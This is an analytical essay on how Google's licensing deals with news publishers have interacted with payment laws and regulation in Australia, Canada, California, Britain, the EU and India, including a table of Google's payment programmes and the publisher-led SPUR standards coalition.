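Almost two and a half years passed between Meta's announcement and the new law. American pressure explains part of the delay. The proposal appeared to stall when the Trump administration threatened tariffs, according to an earlier article from UTS (2026), and Meta later claimed that the levy would breach Australia's trade agreement with the United States. Hope of new deals may also have made the delay easier to accept. When the government delayed the bill again in June 2026, the head of the media group Nine was hopeful that publishers could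 still reach agreements with the platforms. Scott Purcell, co-founder of the small publisher Man of Many, thought every month of delay helped the platforms, according to AdNews' *Publishers are ‘disappointed’ in the government over the NBI delay*.

The new law's first visible effect on small publishers was the loss of a Google agreement worth around A$3 million a year. In November 2026 Google gave notice that it would end the agreement, which was with the Public Interest Publishers Alliance, a group representing about two dozen small publishers. Google had signed it in 2022 for five years but later changed it to a one-year contract that renewed automatically. HeadTopics' *Neues Mediengesetz* quotes Google's letter, which gave the new law as the reason. Google also said it would sign no new commercial deals and that the law offered no incentive to make them.

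That explanation is hard to reconcile with how the levy works. If payments to the alliance counted double, spending A$3 million would have cut Google's charge by A$6 million. Google has agreements with more than 90 Australian news companies, so it shouldn't have trouble reaching eight. The payments may not qualify for the discount, or Google may want to show other governments that publishers can lose their existing deals under a levy.

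AdNews' *Last minute News Bargaining Incentive tweaks 'a meaningful improvement'* (2026) notes that the new law doesn't cover AI platforms, so companies such as OpenAI owe nothing under it. Media companies and Rod Sims, a former head of the competition regulator, had asked the government to consider including these platforms, but it promised to deal with AI separately. In October 2025 the government had ruled out a copyright exception for AI training and asked an advisory group to look at paid licensing.

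### Canada's exemption and California's bargain

Canada's Online News Act, passed in June 2023, also requires large platforms that carry news to bargain with publishers. Meta avoided this requirement by blocking news on Facebook and Instagram starting that August. Google threatened to remove news too, but in November it agreed to pay C$100 million a year, adjusted for inflation. Local News Matters cites a government estimate that this is worth about US$73 million. The broadcasting regulator then exempted Google from bargaining for five years.

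Google paid to comply with the law, and the law made the payment more useful to small publishers than a series of private contracts would have been. A single collective receives the money and divides it among eligible news organisations, so a local newspaper doesn't have to negotiate with Google. But Google's threat to leave seems to have reduced the amount. The government had earlier estimated its draft formula would cost Google C$172 million a year.

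An AI company could copy Meta's tactic by having its chatbot stop fetching a country's news for grounding. But it can't easily remove what a model has already learned from a newspaper's archive, so withdrawing from the country wouldn't undo the training that publishers want payment for.

In California, a deal prevented a law altogether. Legislators were considering two bills in 2024. Buffy Wicks's bill would have made Google, Meta and other platforms negotiate payments with news outlets. Steve Glazer's would have charged platforms a fee to raise about $500 million a year for a local journalism tax credit. The Markup's *California tried to make Google pay news outlets* (2024) describes how Google temporarily removed links to Californian news sites from its search results and said it might stop funding nonprofit newsrooms across the country.

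That August, Governor Newsom's administration, publishers, Google and OpenAI agreed on a five-year, $250 million package that included an AI programme for newsrooms. KQED reported the deal under the headline *California's Deal With Big Tech on Newsroom Funding Kills Revenue-Sharing Legislation*. Glazer's bill would have raised ten times as much over the same period. CalMatters reported that the bill had already failed once to win the two-thirds majority it needed, and that Wicks called the deal the best possible outcome given the industry's opposition. On these figures, the deal was better for publishers only if the bill had less than a 10 percent chance of passing and everyone paid in full.

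The state cut its first contribution to the journalism fund from $30 million to $10 million, and Google then cut its own from $15 million to $10 million. MediaPost's *Google Cuts Funding For California Newsrooms* calculates that the fund would get $20 million instead of $45 million. Newsom planned no new money for the following year, which left Google's next payment in doubt, according to Abridged's *Newsom plans no new journalism funding despite $175 million funding deal*. By then, lawmakers no longer had a pending bill they could use to press for payment.

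### Britain waits for a market

The British government began consulting on AI and copyright in December 2024. Its preferred option would have let AI companies train on copyrighted works unless the owners opted out. It hoped that owners who opted out would then sell licences. Most replies were hostile, and in March 2026 the government said it no longer had a preferred option and would not change the law yet. It also decided to watch how the licensing market developed and not to intervene for the time being. Ministers thus treated private deals as a reason to wait, along with uncertainty about the effects of any reform.

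Waiting leaves British authors with rights that are hard to use. Commercial training in Britain without permission generally infringes copyright, but a company can train its model abroad. In November 2025 the High Court rejected Getty Images' argument that an image generator trained abroad was itself an infringing copy. British copyright law therefore gives AI companies that train abroad less reason to buy licences than it gives those that train in Britain.

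Competition law has moved faster. On 3 June 2026 the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) ordered Google to give publishers effective control over how its generative AI uses their search content, and to explain clearly how it uses that content (CMA, *Google search publisher conduct requirement*, 2026). Publishers can now keep particular pages or sections of a site out of AI Overviews, the summaries above Google's search results. Google must also credit publishers whose content it uses (Radsch, *UK Regulator Staunches Google's AI Content Grab*, 2026).

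The order doesn't require Google to pay publishers, but it affects payment because publishers can't charge Google for content they can't withhold. *Artificial intelligence* (Cousins, 2026), an International Bar Association article, says the CMA wanted to strengthen publishers' bargaining power. Digiday's *Google’s forced AI opt out* reports that the CMA put off a formal rule on fair payment for at least 12 months. The delay gives publishers time to use the new controls to negotiate deals with Google, and if deals follow, Google will have a good argument against the rule.

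However, a right to refuse may not give one newspaper much leverage. If ten newspapers cover the same story and one opts out, Google can summarise the other nine, and the one that opted out loses any visits the summary would have sent it. All ten would have to refuse together to pressure Google.

### What the EU code requires

European law already allows companies to copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining, which includes at least some AI training, unless the owner has reserved the right. The copyright chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models tells companies how to respect that choice. Signatories promise to:

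- adopt a copyright policy and put it into practice;
- avoid bypassing paywalls, and exclude known piracy sites when they collect data from the web;
- obey machine-readable instructions not to copy, such as those in a site's robots.txt file;
- take steps to stop their models from producing infringing copies;
- give copyright owners a contact and a way to complain.

Much like the CMA's order, the chapter supports licensing deals but doesn't require them. If a publisher reserves its rights, a company can leave the publisher's work out instead of buying a licence.

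In a March 2026 resolution, the European Parliament asked for further measures, including fair payment for the use of protected works in generative AI. It opposed a global licence that would let companies train on everything for a flat fee. The resolution isn't binding, and only the European Commission can propose the legislation. Still, the request shows that the licensing deals signed by then had not persuaded Parliament's members that the market was working.

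A 2019 European directive also led to a large number of deals. It gave press publishers a right over online uses of their articles, and Google now pays more than 5,500 European publications to show extended previews, including in its AI search features. Google says its offers depend on criteria such as how often a site appears in search and how much advertising revenue the relevant pages earn. But even a legal right to payment needs enforcement. In March 2024 France's competition authority fined Google €250 million for breaking promises about how it would negotiate with publishers. The authority also found that Google had used publishers' content for its chatbot, then called Bard, without telling them.

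### India's compulsory licence

A committee set up by India's commerce ministry drew the opposite conclusion from Britain's. In December 2025 it proposed that AI developers should be free to train on any work they had lawfully accessed, without owners being able to refuse, but should have to pay for it. A single body would collect and distribute the royalties, and a government-appointed committee would set the rate as a share of revenue from AI systems.

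The committee considered leaving payment to voluntary licensing deals. It argued for legislation partly because it thought that negotiating these deals would be slow and expensive, and that small creators and start-ups would do worst.

A royalty based on revenue would be easier on start-ups than a flat fee, because a developer that had not yet sold anything would pay nothing. Large publishers have more reason to object, because they would lose the power to hold out for a better price. The technology trade body Nasscom dissented from the proposal and wanted a free exception for training that owners could opt out of.

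Such a law would make private training licences largely pointless in India. Companies might still pay for fast, reliable access to today's news, since permission to copy an article doesn't oblige the publisher to deliver it.

### What Google pays for

Digiday's *A guide to Google’s AI licensing programs for publishers* and Erickson's *Google’s ongoing commitment to supporting the information ecosystem* describe several payment programmes that Google runs.

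| Programme | What Google pays for | Size | How the price is set |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Contribution Pilot | Content that "meaningfully contributed" to an AI answer | About 100 publishers in September 2026 | Google's estimate of its value |
| News AI Pilot | Wider rights to use articles, for features such as summaries and audio briefings | Over 400 publications | Negotiation |
| News Showcase | Choosing and supplying stories for panels in Google's news products | Over 2,800 publications | Fixed monthly fee |
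| Extended News Previews | Showing press content in European search results | Over 5,500 publications | Criteria such as display and advertising revenue |
| Content Offer Pilot | Large specialised or offline datasets | Tested with thousands of content owners | Negotiation |

The largest programme in the table is the one that follows from a law. The News AI Pilot has grown from a plan for about 20 national outlets in July 2025 to more than 400 publications in October 2026. But Google asked participants to grant broad rights over how it uses their content, according to PYMNTS's *Google Tells News Publishers to Share Content for AI Training* (2026). A publisher that has granted those rights may have less to claim if a later law entitles it to payment.

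Small publishers have gained little from the Contribution Pilot. Digiday reports that for several small and medium-sized participants, the payments came to less than a tenth of 1 percent of their advertising revenue. Reported payments range from under $1,000 over several months to more than $1 million a year. Google doesn't disclose its formula, which one manager familiar with the programme called a "black box", according to MediaNews' *Cztery główne programy licencyjne Google, do trzech tylko z zaproszenia*.

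The number of participants in licensing deals is a poor guide to whether voluntary payment works. Google can tell legislators that it has licensing partnerships with more than 3,000 publishers, platforms and content providers, but legislators can't see how many of those partners receive a meaningful sum.

### The June 2026 policy paper

Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026), published on 25 June, says only that the company is "exploring" new kinds of partnership and "value-exchange models". It mentions the pilot that pays for grounding, and deals for specialised material that isn't public. Press coverage made this sound like a larger concession on payment than it was. The phrase "new value exchange" comes from the headline of Brooker (2026), *Google accepts need for 'new value exchange' with publishers*.

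The paper argues that training AI models on public web data is fair use in the United States and should remain legal. It also says developers should let website owners opt out through robots.txt, because such controls "enable markets to work". As Search Engine Journal points out, publishers and regulators want payment and a requirement to ask permission first, but the paper offers neither.

Erickson's article is where Google comes closest to presenting its deals as an alternative to legislation. After listing the company's payments and controls, he writes that cross-industry collaboration works better than "top-down, fragmented regulations". He is discussing technical standards for publishers' preferences and doesn't explicitly argue against a payment law, but a legislator could easily read the article as a case for leaving the matter to the industry.

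Digiday's *The Rundown* reports that Google also told British lawmakers it would pay for access but not for training, and declined to describe AI Overviews as a use of journalism that it should pay for. The Contribution Pilot, however, pays for content that improves those summaries. Google can make such payments without accepting that it owes them, and can stop when the pilot ends.

### Whether the timing followed regulators

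The CMA's order clearly prompted one of Google's announcements. *Google regulation crackdown in UK over AI use of publisher content* (Ponsford, 2026) reports that on the day of the order, Google said it would begin testing a control that lets website owners manage how their content appears in its AI search features. Google planned to extend the change worldwide, so a British rule may have helped publishers in countries that have no such rule.

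The evidence on payments is weaker. The policy paper appeared 22 days after the CMA's order, but it addresses American policymakers and covers topics ranging from frontier safety to electricity. The News AI Pilot started in December 2025, the same week that the European Commission opened an antitrust investigation into Google's use of publishers' content for AI. Google can't have invented the programme in response, because Bloomberg's *Google in Licensing Talks With News Groups, Following AI Rivals* (2025) had reported the plan in July. But the CMA had already proposed stronger rights for publishers in June 2025.

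Regulators made announcements so often in these two years that almost any launch date would have followed one. Google also had a commercial reason to pay publishers, because OpenAI and others had been signing deals with them since 2023. Google's internal documents might show whether regulation or competition mattered more. Without them, comparing the terms Google offers in different countries would be more informative than looking at dates. If Google were paying to prevent payment laws, it should offer better terms where such a law is likely than in similar countries where it isn't, but the terms are confidential.

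### Publishers set their own standards

Publishers have begun to organise so that they depend less on what each AI company chooses to offer. The Guardian, the Financial Times, the Telegraph, the BBC and Sky News announced the Standards for Publisher Usage Rights (SPUR) coalition in February 2026. *AI licensing coalition SPUR in huge expansion* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that almost 20 more publishers joined in June. The Associated Press later became SPUR's first American founding member.

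SPUR wants shared technical standards so that publishers can track, price and charge for each use of their content by an AI company, as Digiday's *WTF is SPUR’s publisher-run Content Telemetry Framework?* explains. This would address the "black box" problem, because a publisher could check a payment against its own record of use. It would help small publishers most if they could adopt the system without hiring engineers and lawyers. Several associations representing independent publishers have joined SPUR as affiliates.

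SPUR's standards could measure how AI companies use articles, but they don't oblige the companies to pay. Competition law also restricts price-fixing by rivals, and the small Australian publishers needed the regulator's permission to bargain with Google as a group. The standards could still help a regulator impose fair payment by supplying the reliable count of use it would need, much as C2PA supplied a format for labelling laws. But if AI companies adopt the standards and start paying, ministers who prefer to wait will have better evidence that the market can work without a law.

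### When deals replaced a law

Deals replaced a law most completely in California, where legislators dropped their bills in return for funding. In Australia, deals replaced designation under the bargaining code for three years, but the code stayed in force. In Canada, Google's deal put the law into effect on terms that suited the company. For AI, Britain is the clearest case of a government waiting while a licensing market develops, and it hasn't promised to legislate if the market fails.

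After payments fell, the outcome depended on whether the government still wanted a law. Australia passed a stronger law after Meta withdrew, although publishers went without Meta's money in the meantime. In California, payments shrank within a year. The state had cut its own contribution first, which left it in a weak position to insist that Google pay more.

A government that accepts deals instead of a law can reduce this risk by deciding beforehand what will happen if the deals end. Australia's old code left that decision to the Treasurer, who had good reason to hesitate. Under the new levy, a platform that lets its deals lapse automatically owes more. Individual publishers can still lose out, as Google's small partners did in November, because the levy goes into a common fund and may not reach those whose contracts have ended.
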